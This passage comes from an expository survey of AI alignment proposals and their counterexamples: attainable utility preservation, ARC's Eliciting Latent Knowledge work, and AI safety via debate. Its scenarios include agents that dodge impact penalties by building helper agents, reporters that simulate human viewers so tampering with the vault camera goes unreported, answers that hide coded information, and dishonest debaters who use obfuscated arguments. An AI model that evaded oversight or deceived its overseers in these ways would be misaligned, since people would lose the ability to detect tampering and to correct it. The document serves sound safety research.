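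The counterexample satisfies every part of AUP's definition and does not contradict the convergence theorem. It refutes the adequacy claim that an agent has little impact if its attainable utilities stay the same. For the counterexample to work, the agent must be able to show the helper its behaviour, and in practice it must finish the program before the machine. Armstrong could not show that this is always possible, but he thought a very capable agent could usually do it.

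How much freedom the helper has depends on the baseline. With stepwise inaction, it has complete freedom after the first turn or two, unless the measure includes inaction rollouts. The agent is idle both in these rollouts and in reality, so the helper cannot tell them apart and has to keep within the restriction. With inaction from the start, the helper must hold the agent's attainable utilities near their baseline values indefinitely. It still escapes part of the restriction, because it only has to avoid pressing the red button, whereas the original agent was not allowed to become able to press it sooner.

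In his overview of the problem, dated 24 February 2020, Armstrong judged that a helper would mostly defeat AUP even if the baseline were inaction from the start. Relative reachability would still work with that baseline, because it requires the agent to keep its options open and a helper does not change that. Twenty billion questions would also still work, because it counts changes to the world no matter who makes them. Stepwise inaction, which had prevented offsetting, was the baseline most vulnerable to helpers.

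### Turner's repair

Turner pointed out that Armstrong had, without saying so, added programming other robots to the agent's set of actions. He could have objected on that ground, but he called the addition valid and described the problem as the main open challenge in impact measurement.

Three days after Armstrong's overview, Turner published a new version of AUP in which the agent's own task reward replaces the auxiliary functions. If V(s) is the most task reward the agent could expect from state s onwards, the penalty is

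λ × max(E[V after a] − E[V after ∅], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The old version assumed that an agent cannot become much better at its own goal without its other abilities changing. Armstrong's helper violates that assumption. Turner removed the need for the assumption by measuring the agent's ability at its own goal directly. This is the designer's counterpart of lemma-incorporation. In the off-switch world, the new agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas AUP without rollouts had disabled it for any λ up to 1.

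Armstrong then found a helper that defeats this version too. If the agent finishes the helper on schedule, the helper holds the agent back for one turn and then maximises the task reward. If the agent pauses first, it finishes the helper a turn late, but the helper starts work at once. Either way the agent loses one turn, so by the measure, building the helper is never better than doing nothing, and the penalty is zero throughout. Turner included this counterexample in an appendix to his post and wrote that he basically agreed with it.

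The repair also had another drawback. Breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the task leaves V unchanged, so the new penalty ignores it. One critic objected that the measure could no longer prevent side effects even in principle, and that Turner had tested it in only one gridworld. Turner said openly that he had moved from limiting side effects to limiting power, a change of subject like the one Lakatos's Pi describes. SafeLife's results for the original version are no evidence for the new one.

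Turner remained hopeful in 2020. He wrote that people had repeatedly told him some problem doomed AUP, and that it had usually turned out to be a design choice he could fix. He gave a 65% probability that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks with agents less capable than humans, and 25% that there is a simple formula that would prevent catastrophes. He has since added a warning to these posts that treating reward functions as an agent's goals is a misconception. If he is right, the problem extends beyond helpers, because every calculation in this section rests on the assumption that the agent maximises its reward.

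### Leaving helpers out of scope

A designer could still restrict the guarantee to agents that do not build other agents. This condition is sensible for a vacuum cleaner, because an engineer can check that it cannot build or program anything. The agents in SafeLife also had no realistic way of building other agents, so their results still hold.

The restriction is much harder to defend for powerful agents. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty that would hold even for a superintelligent AI, but the restriction excludes the agents most likely to need one. It is also unclear what the restriction excludes. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor could press the blue button just as well as a robot. The boulder's path depends on the laws of physics and how the agent pushed it, and the same is true of a robot with a fixed program. A rule against subagents would have to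 distinguish the two.

Dropping the word "subagent" does not help, because the agent can avoid the penalty without one. Suppose the penalty applies only to gains in power. An agent that locks its own steering can then walk past the red button without penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button and its measured power does not rise. The underlying fault is that the agent can change what the formula measures by restricting its own future actions. To exclude the counterexample, a designer would have to exclude every agent that can restrict itself in this way, including most machines with a lock or a timer.

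Counting the helper's abilities along with the agent's would be better than excluding the helper, but it requires the same distinction. If the measure counts everybody's abilities, the agent has a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the goals in question. Nayebi stipulates that created agents inherit all five of his utilities, one of which is a form of AUP. With this rule an engineer at least knows what to build, but the rule still depends on recognising a created agent.

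### Recent uses

Researchers still use these measures, along with older design choices. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019, including that an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. Armstrong's agent relies on that property when it does nothing while its helper works. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures suit only simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. SafeLife's agents saw only a 25-by-25 window of a larger board, so partial observation does not rule out impact measures, although the board is not an open-ended environment.

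Impact measures use a baseline to constrain what an agent does, whereas *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses one to judge how well an agent performs. The paper cites a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human, in which the baseline is an agent that always does so. In the highway example, the comparison would then be with a car that a person is driving rather than a car that nobody is driving.

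Lindner and colleagues repeated Armstrong's warning that a designer who lowers the penalty weight λ step by step may go straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to scores other than attainable utility and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is more useful than a weight found by trial and error, at least where single failures are tolerable, because a low long-run rate still allows one disaster. Adjusting λ cannot penalize a helper that leaves every score unchanged, because the penalty is then λ times zero.

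## Eliciting latent knowledge and the builder–breaker method

Harms's formula was public for 17 months before anyone noticed the counterexample that defeated it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, tries to find such counterexamples before it adopts a proposal. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a problem, their own attempts to solve it, and the counterexample to each attempt.

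### The guarded vault

An AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for people to operate. A trained model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might keep a thief out, while another might let him take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look the same in both cases.

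To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the picture in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues call this information *latent knowledge* because it affects the predictor's computation but does not appear in its output. They want to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's computation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

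The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but this doesn't guarantee truthful answers in harder situations, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms, while the *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

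| Is the diamond there? | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| No, after a clumsy theft | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| No, after a theft hidden by a perfect fake | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only situations like those in the first two rows, where the answers agree. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator even scores higher, because it reproduces the mistake.

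### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
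5. The builder can argue that the case is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

In the usual test case, the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, so that anyone who knows some of the values can calculate probabilities for the rest. Real neural networks are much messier, but the builder cannot reject the case as unrealistic. The strategy has to work in every case that is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, however improbable, which leaves little room for monster-barring.

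The rules also restrict the breaker, whose counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information that shows the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they set borderline cases aside and call what remains the "narrow" version of the problem. The builder's solution can use only slightly more computing power than the unsafe system it replaces, because otherwise people would have a strong incentive to build the unsafe one.

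A win for the breaker shows that nothing in the strategy prevents training from producing the human simulator, not that training would produce it. Each counterexample therefore refutes the claim that a strategy works in every case, but the strategy might still work in practice. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that the obvious method would produce a truthful reporter.

### Better training data

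The human simulator defeats the obvious method because the labels contain only the judgments of people watching the video. The builder next proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a human could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and loses reward.

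The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better observer who checks for all hundred flaws. Its answers match the operator's throughout training, but it still uses only human concepts. If the AI later corrupts the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human understands, this reporter will report that the diamond is safe.

In the next round, the builder uses AI assistants to extend human understanding. The assistants run experiments and explain the results, so the operator can carry out and label attacks that nobody could previously have understood. Making the assistants honest is itself an unsolved problem, but Christiano and colleagues assume they are honest to see whether the strategy would work even then. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which trains the predictor through small adjustments, may give it some knowledge using far fewer resources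 than any science that people can follow. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts its shape. The assistants would then run out of resources before they understood everything the predictor had learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human they can produce would pass every test and still miss the most sophisticated tampering.

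This counterexample depends on the limit on computing power. A builder with an unlimited budget could answer that the assistants would eventually catch up.

The builder then proposes imitative generalization, which searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict the videos best. If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, people can use gradient descent too. But the best predictive model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from the aliens who are simulating it. We could run the code and watch ourselves walk around, but we would still have to work out which parts of it were people. They call this task *ontology identification*. The builder faces the original difficulty again, because the model is unfamiliar and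 the builder cannot tell a correct translation from a convincing one.

### Penalties for the human simulator

Since the two reporters behave identically in training, the builder can try to distinguish them by how they compute their answers. The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty for complexity might favour the direct translator. The breaker replies that the human model has a fixed size, while the predictor can grow without any obvious limit. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, working out from its state how many people are in a room could be more complicated than simulating a person.

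A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, but the breaker's case is weaker because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to do its own reasoning from the video. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of training questions would make the honest translator faster than the simulator.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it reads. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator must also read the later computation that determines whether the viewer will ever notice, so it receives a larger penalty.

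The breaker proposes a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and then takes the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor has not yet determined whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already clear that a human viewer will believe it is there. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it computes either that the diamond will be there or that the human will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, it may produce a reporter that outputs "yes" before the theft has happened.

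Two further penalties used other differences between the reporters. One penalized reporters that would work with many different predictors, as a human simulator would because it needs only the video. A bad reporter can escape this penalty by checking for the predictor it expects and outputting nonsense if it finds another. The other penalized inconsistent answers across similar situations. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could learn to give consistent answers, but they called their argument "very far from watertight".

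Every strategy had a counterexample, though the later counterexamples were less conclusive than the early ones. Christiano gave a 50% chance that the problem was solvable in the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The prize contest

ARC then invited other people to play the builder. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), an entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it withstood every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need a new one. Ideas that were especially promising or hard to break could win up to $50,000.

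ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000 (*ELK prize results*, 2022). Some entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The table gives six of the main families of proposals.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random number to choose among the situations a human would think possible. |
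| Penalise reporters that another model could adapt to predict human behaviour | The reporter is a human simulator with scrambled code, which is too hard to adapt. |
| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | The reporter hides coded information in answers people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. |
| Require similar answers whenever the predictor's internal states are similar | The predictor stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes the state but reverses the truth, so the honest reporter looks erratic. |
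| Make the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters one answer, then check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter treats one small part of the state as a signal. Changing the signal prompts it to simulate what a human would say about the altered situation. |
| Start with a simple predictor and an honest reporter, and update both gradually | The predictor develops a second way of predicting the world. Adding a human simulator for the new part is easier than learning to translate it. |

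The first two families earned at most honourable mentions, since ARC considered their counterexamples already known or easy to construct. The others won prizes because each forced the breaker to make an additional pessimistic assumption. Under the game's own rules, this earns no credit, because a proposal that fails only if several unlikely things are true at once still fails. But such a proposal may be very useful in practice.

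ARC's staff acted as both breaker and judge, and acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls". The results are good evidence that the human simulator is hard to exclude on paper, since scores of people tried and none succeeded. They provide little evidence about how often training would produce one.

### The dispute over worst-case reasoning

Christiano had already defended this way of working in *My research methodology* (2021). His main argument is that it lets researchers reject bad ideas with little work, because thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than finding out how the algorithm behaves in practice. Researchers can also work with very simple cases, and they don't have to guess what future AI will be like. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure. He also thought there was perhaps an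 even chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter.

The method allows a builder to exclude a case. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating individual atoms, then realised that the story was impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself. Excluding this case did not remove the problem, since an AI with merely unfamiliar concepts causes the same trouble. If a story instead contradicts some fact about the world, he recommends stating that fact as an assumption that alignment depends on, which is close to lemma-incorporation.

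Abram Demski, who won a prize for the proposal about altering the predictor's state, extended the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). In his version, the builder can claim that a plan will *probably* work, but must state the assumptions that make failure improbable. The breaker must offer counterexamples plausible enough to matter. For example, if the builder's argument requires at least one coin to land heads, the breaker can object that they might all land tails. With ten coins, this happens about once in a thousand attempts, which may be too often when the stakes are high, but with a billion coins the builder can ignore the objection. An improbable counterexample can still be worrying if it suggests many others like it, because together they may be probable.

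Demski also regards the game as cooperative, since both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. A helpful breaker looks for the case that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. A fiddly technical objection is good news for the builder, because it suggests that the breaker found nothing wrong with the basic idea. He adds that outsiders often mistake a breaker's move for a prediction. Researchers who ask "What if the agent seizes control of its own reward signal?" may not expect this to happen, but they mean that the training signal cannot rule it out.

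Alex Turner, whose work on impact measures had met many counterexamples, objected in the comments. He thought the game encouraged researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they were exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was an AI that has learned by imitating human data and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. The rewards might strengthen a tendency to seek diamonds, or a tendency to seek whatever the training process rewards. Turner conjectured that if the first few updates strengthened the tendency to seek diamonds, the other tendency might never develop. He wanted researchers to investigate which conditions lead to each result, but he often saw them conclude that basic reinforcement learning would not work and turn to something much more elaborate.

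Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument or to test the assumption. He thought a counterexample should lower a researcher's estimate of an approach without ruling out a return to it. But he admitted to a bias against such tests, because he did not see how observations of today's models could support confident conclusions about far more capable ones. Turner conceded that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not Demski's idealised version. They still disagreed about whether large networks would come to model their own training.

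ARC accepts part of Turner's criticism. *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, a summary on its website, acknowledges that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty, and that recent evidence has made this failure look more likely. This evidence supports the breaker's choice of cases, but it doesn't answer Turner's point that a strategy that fails in the worst case may still be the best one available.

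### From the vault to mechanistic explanations

After the contest, ARC looked for a way to detect tampering without first translating the predictor's concepts. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes finding an explanation of why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in training examples that contain no tampering. One would then check whether that explanation still applies to a new input. It should not apply if the camera shows the diamond only because of a fake screen.

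David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, described the difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a series of posts that ARC publicised on its own website. His greatest worry was that some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" only because its training data did. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which facts researchers should accept without further explanation. If they also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", their explanation will not reveal a model that behaves well only to avoid detection.

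He raised a similar problem about explanations that refer to goals. We expect food in a shop because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Similarly, we could explain why the camera shows a safe diamond by saying that a competent AI wants it to show one. But that explanation would work equally well whether the AI was protecting the diamond or helping a thief.

Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, first replied that a theory of explanations for neural networks would be valuable even without the larger plan. After further discussion, he agreed that any realistic use of the theory in alignment would face the problem of brute facts.

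ARC also adopted a more concrete goal in 2025. Developers usually estimate how often a model fails by running it on random inputs. If it fails once in a billion inputs, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that analysing a model's internal workings can do at least as well as random sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, gives the average-case version, in which every architecture and level of precision has some mechanistic estimator that performs at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture.

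ARC acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. Roughly, it means never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC's example concerns the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 520 qualify. A sampling estimate for the whole range is 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that each number has an even chance of qualifying, independently of the others. The 20 cases above the expected 500 are then simply added to the total expected for the whole range, which gives about 50.000002%. This approach fails badly if the presumption is wrong, but ARC expects that some further argument would then correct it.

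The approach has succeeded for one simple type of neural network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) showed, in theory and in experiments, that a method that uses no samples beats random sampling for wide, untrained networks. ARC has also worked on random logic problems and other mathematical objects in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026). It has launched a second contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. Unlike the 2022 entries, these algorithms can be compared by their accuracy and the compute they use, so nobody has to judge whether a story is plausible.

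Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He describes its programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for a neural network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

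### Whether the standard changed

The average-case principle is weaker than the standard ARC set itself in 2021, which required a strategy for the vault to work whatever the predictor had learned. An estimator that does well on average over random networks can be badly wrong about a particular network, and training will have made any dangerous network far from random.

ARC still wants estimates that hold up against a deceptive model, though it does not present this principle as a guarantee of safety. *A Mike's-Eye View* notes that most cryptographers believe a form of obfuscation can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. In the worst case, a model's weights would be scrambled like this, and studying them would be hopeless. The proposed answer is to watch the network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms,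 for the estimator to use as advice. This adds a condition to the claim, but one a developer can meet. However, it is still unclear how to turn structure into advice, and according to the account, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

Advice also makes part of the programme hard to refute. If an estimate for a trained network is wrong, ARC can say that the right advice was missing. Without a limit on how long the advice may be or how hard it may be to find, ARC can always give this reply, and the principle comes close to a Definition P. Christiano's second bet supplies a limit, which is that explanations should be roughly as hard to find as the behaviour they explain. The claim about random networks needs no advice, so a failure there would count directly against it.

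ARC has raised its standard in one respect. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, Christiano no longer accepts brute facts about a purely computational system. If a model playing a particular opponent at chess is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive that figure more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Only facts about the outside world, such as which words follow "Barack", can go unexplained. This answers Matolcsi's question about which facts need explaining, but it makes ARC's programme much more ambitious.

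In the same comment, Christiano narrows the scope. Matolcsi had asked what happens if the AI guarding the vault builds another AI to do the job. Christiano replies that ARC cannot promise that the new AI will be aligned, and that its agenda is about "how to align AI systems in the current paradigm". In 2021, he and his colleagues had wanted strategies that would work however far developers scaled up their models. He makes the restriction openly, on the grounds that an aligned AI may fail at alignment research as at any other task.

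The original question about the diamond also remains open. ARC has mostly set aside, for now, anomaly detection, which was supposed to answer it, and *A Mike's-Eye View* "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. ARC now hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model to reduce that figure. This requires a mathematical function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. For the vault, the function would have to register whether the diamond is really there. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls finding such a function the most neglected part of the agenda.

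## AI safety by debate and the obfuscated-arguments problem

ARC's recent work tries to find out what a model knows by analysing its internal workings. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting such information from a second AI that has a reason to reveal it. Two systems, here called Alice and Bob, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

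### Counting primes

Suppose Alice says that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. If she answers 15 below 50 and 11 above, he points to the upper half, which contains only 10. She divides that half, and he again picks the part with the false count. After at most seven divisions, a single number is left, perhaps 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only needs to check her additions and notice that 91 is 7 × 13.

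Irving and colleagues generalised this with a theorem in which an algorithm replaces the human judge. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can solve the problems in the class NP. Theorem 1 states that a debate with polynomially many statements and optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

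The proof uses the known fact that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as "there is a move x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a move x₂ …, and the judge accepts at the end". Alice picks the moves and Bob picks the replies, so Alice can force a win if the statement is true, and otherwise Bob can.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob must know the true number of primes in every range Alice mentions, which is easy below 100 but infeasible for numbers hundreds of digits long. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues stated the first assumption, called the theorem an analogy, and said that only experiments could show whether lying is harder than refuting in a given setting. In their small experiment, debate raised a classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw only six pixels of each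 handwritten digit.

### An error that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates in which people played all the roles and argued about physics problems, such as the behaviour of icebergs or a ball on a string. The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient, a move that Lakatos's teacher refuses to make. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which has no access to what was said afterwards.

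The researchers had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments containing a fatal error that neither debater can find. They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

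Suppose the liar divides the range that contains the smaller factor into ten parts, divides each part into ten, and divides each of those into ten again. Only one of the 1,000 resulting ranges contains the factor. The honest debater has to guess three times, with a 1 in 10 chance each time, so in 999 debates out of 1,000 the judge ends up examining a true claim and the liar wins. The judge could instead reject any long argument whose critic says it contains an error somewhere, but then a liar could defeat a correct 1,000-step proof by saying the same thing.

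Barnes and Christiano doubted that RSA-2048 would cause trouble, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a short proof are easier to find than factors. They were more worried about physics, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports their answer, and repeats. Even a dishonest debater doesn't know which subclaims are false. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them already had about 30 parts when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be 99% sure of a single part to favour the honest side.

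Theorem 1 still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the error. But the counterexample is global for the informal claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for debaters that anyone could build. Barnes and Christiano gave up much of the original hope. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, roughly those with a written proof that a quick randomised check can verify.

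### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offered a first repair. Alice writes out all her reasoning in steps that a person could judge, predicting what a person would say wherever the task calls for human judgment. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, and a human judge checks only that step. Suppose Alice has to decide whether each of 500 studies of caffeine and learning has clear methodological flaws. Bob can search her decisions for one that a person would reject, and the judge then reads only that study. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited resources.

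However, the full argument may be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, considers an AI that solves a problem with learned shortcuts. If the solution takes 1,000 steps, and each would need 1,000 more to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps. If Bob could pick one of the first 1,000 steps and make Alice justify only that one, she would have to write just 2,000. But Bob may be unable to tell which of the 1,000 steps is false, which is the obfuscated-arguments problem again.

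This is lemma-incorporation, because the new condition comes from the step that failed. Bob can find an error if Alice has written everything out in terms he can check, so the theorem requires her to do so. This requirement removes much of debate's original appeal, which was that a short exchange could stand in for an enormous argument nobody had written.

### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to short exchanges but gave Bob a different job:

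1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. His estimates can depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that the human can judge.

Alice earns a reward if Bob's estimates for the subclaims are inconsistent with his estimate for the claim above them, or if his last estimate disagrees with the human, provided she predicted the direction of the error. She is penalized for wrong predictions. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so that Bob cannot gain by lying early and telling the truth at the end.

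Suppose Alice's claim requires ten subclaims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim for the human to judge and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has defeated an obfuscated argument without finding the error.

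Now suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same estimates. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only 0.1 off on each subclaim, so an honest Alice can gain only 0.1 by challenging one. If each subclaim rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten, his error can shrink to 0.001 by the time the human gives a verdict.

The protocol therefore needs a *stability* condition, which requires that small errors about the subclaims not produce a large error about the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's estimates for the subclaims are all within ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the main claim is within ρε of the truth. If the main claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, ρ is 10. If it needs the support of a majority of many pieces of evidence, and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4.

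The theorem establishes completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable at each of its d levels, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Only completeness requires stability, so if stability fails, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still gains almost nothing.

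This meaning of ρ-stability and these bounds come from the appendix in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem. The main text states a different condition. It requires errors to shrink by at least half between the subclaims and the main claim, and it covers only cases where each of Bob's estimates is nearly right whatever the earlier subclaims turn out to be. But Bob's errors can all occur together. Suppose 99 pieces of evidence are all sound, and Bob says there is a 90% chance that all are sound and a 10% chance that none is. He is off by 0.1 on each piece and also by 0.1 on whether most are sound, so the error has not shrunk. The condition in the appendix covers such estimates and allows errors to grow by a factor of up to ρ.

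### Whether real arguments are stable

Barnes responded in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the paper for general readers. She was impressed by the mathematics but called the paper's title "a bit misleading", because the protocol does not solve the examples in her 2020 post. In that post she asked for a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol that rejects every fragile argument is safe from liars, but it also rejects honest arguments that are fragile. She pointed out that requiring stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The condition in the paper's appendix allows such a proof, but its ρ is so large that the debate does little better than checking steps at random. Losing these arguments matters less in mathematics, where a proof assistant can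 check every step, than in physics or policy.

Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. He and Brown-Cohen had written that they did not know whether most questions have stable arguments, and nobody has measured this. Barnes thought her honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. She also thought it was easy to find things a model could learn without having a compact, stable argument for them, such as how to translate a language without having seen translated examples.

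The condition refers to the true answers, so nobody can check it directly in this protocol. Developers can instead look at Alice's average reward after training, since a low average would mean that something had failed. This indirect check is enough as long as stability affects only usefulness.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Safety depends on that independence, which they acknowledge no number of questions to the judge can establish. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note on this method, gives the example of 1,000 reports that each have a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority of the reports will practically never be wrong. But if all 1,000 rely on the same dataset, the majority is wrong 1%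 of the time, and checking individual reports reveals nothing unusual. Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes any number of reports worth no more than 100 independent ones.

Other commenters found unstated assumptions in the summary. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the error is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that he and his colleagues had taken this for granted for so long that they had failed to say it. Another asked about a judge with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to believe cheerful claims. Irving conceded that such a bias can make the result unsafe before the debate begins, because it would corrupt the full argument that the debate is supposed to summarise.

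The soundness guarantee is also weaker than it seems. The proof produces a suitable Bob through a learning procedure that nobody could run, because every step requires the true answers. The upper limit on this Bob's size includes a factor of at least 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims. Since 2^(2q) is about 260,000 for nine subclaims and 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99, Bob is guaranteed to need little more computing power than Alice only if she uses few subclaims at a time.

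### Checking sensitivity during the debate

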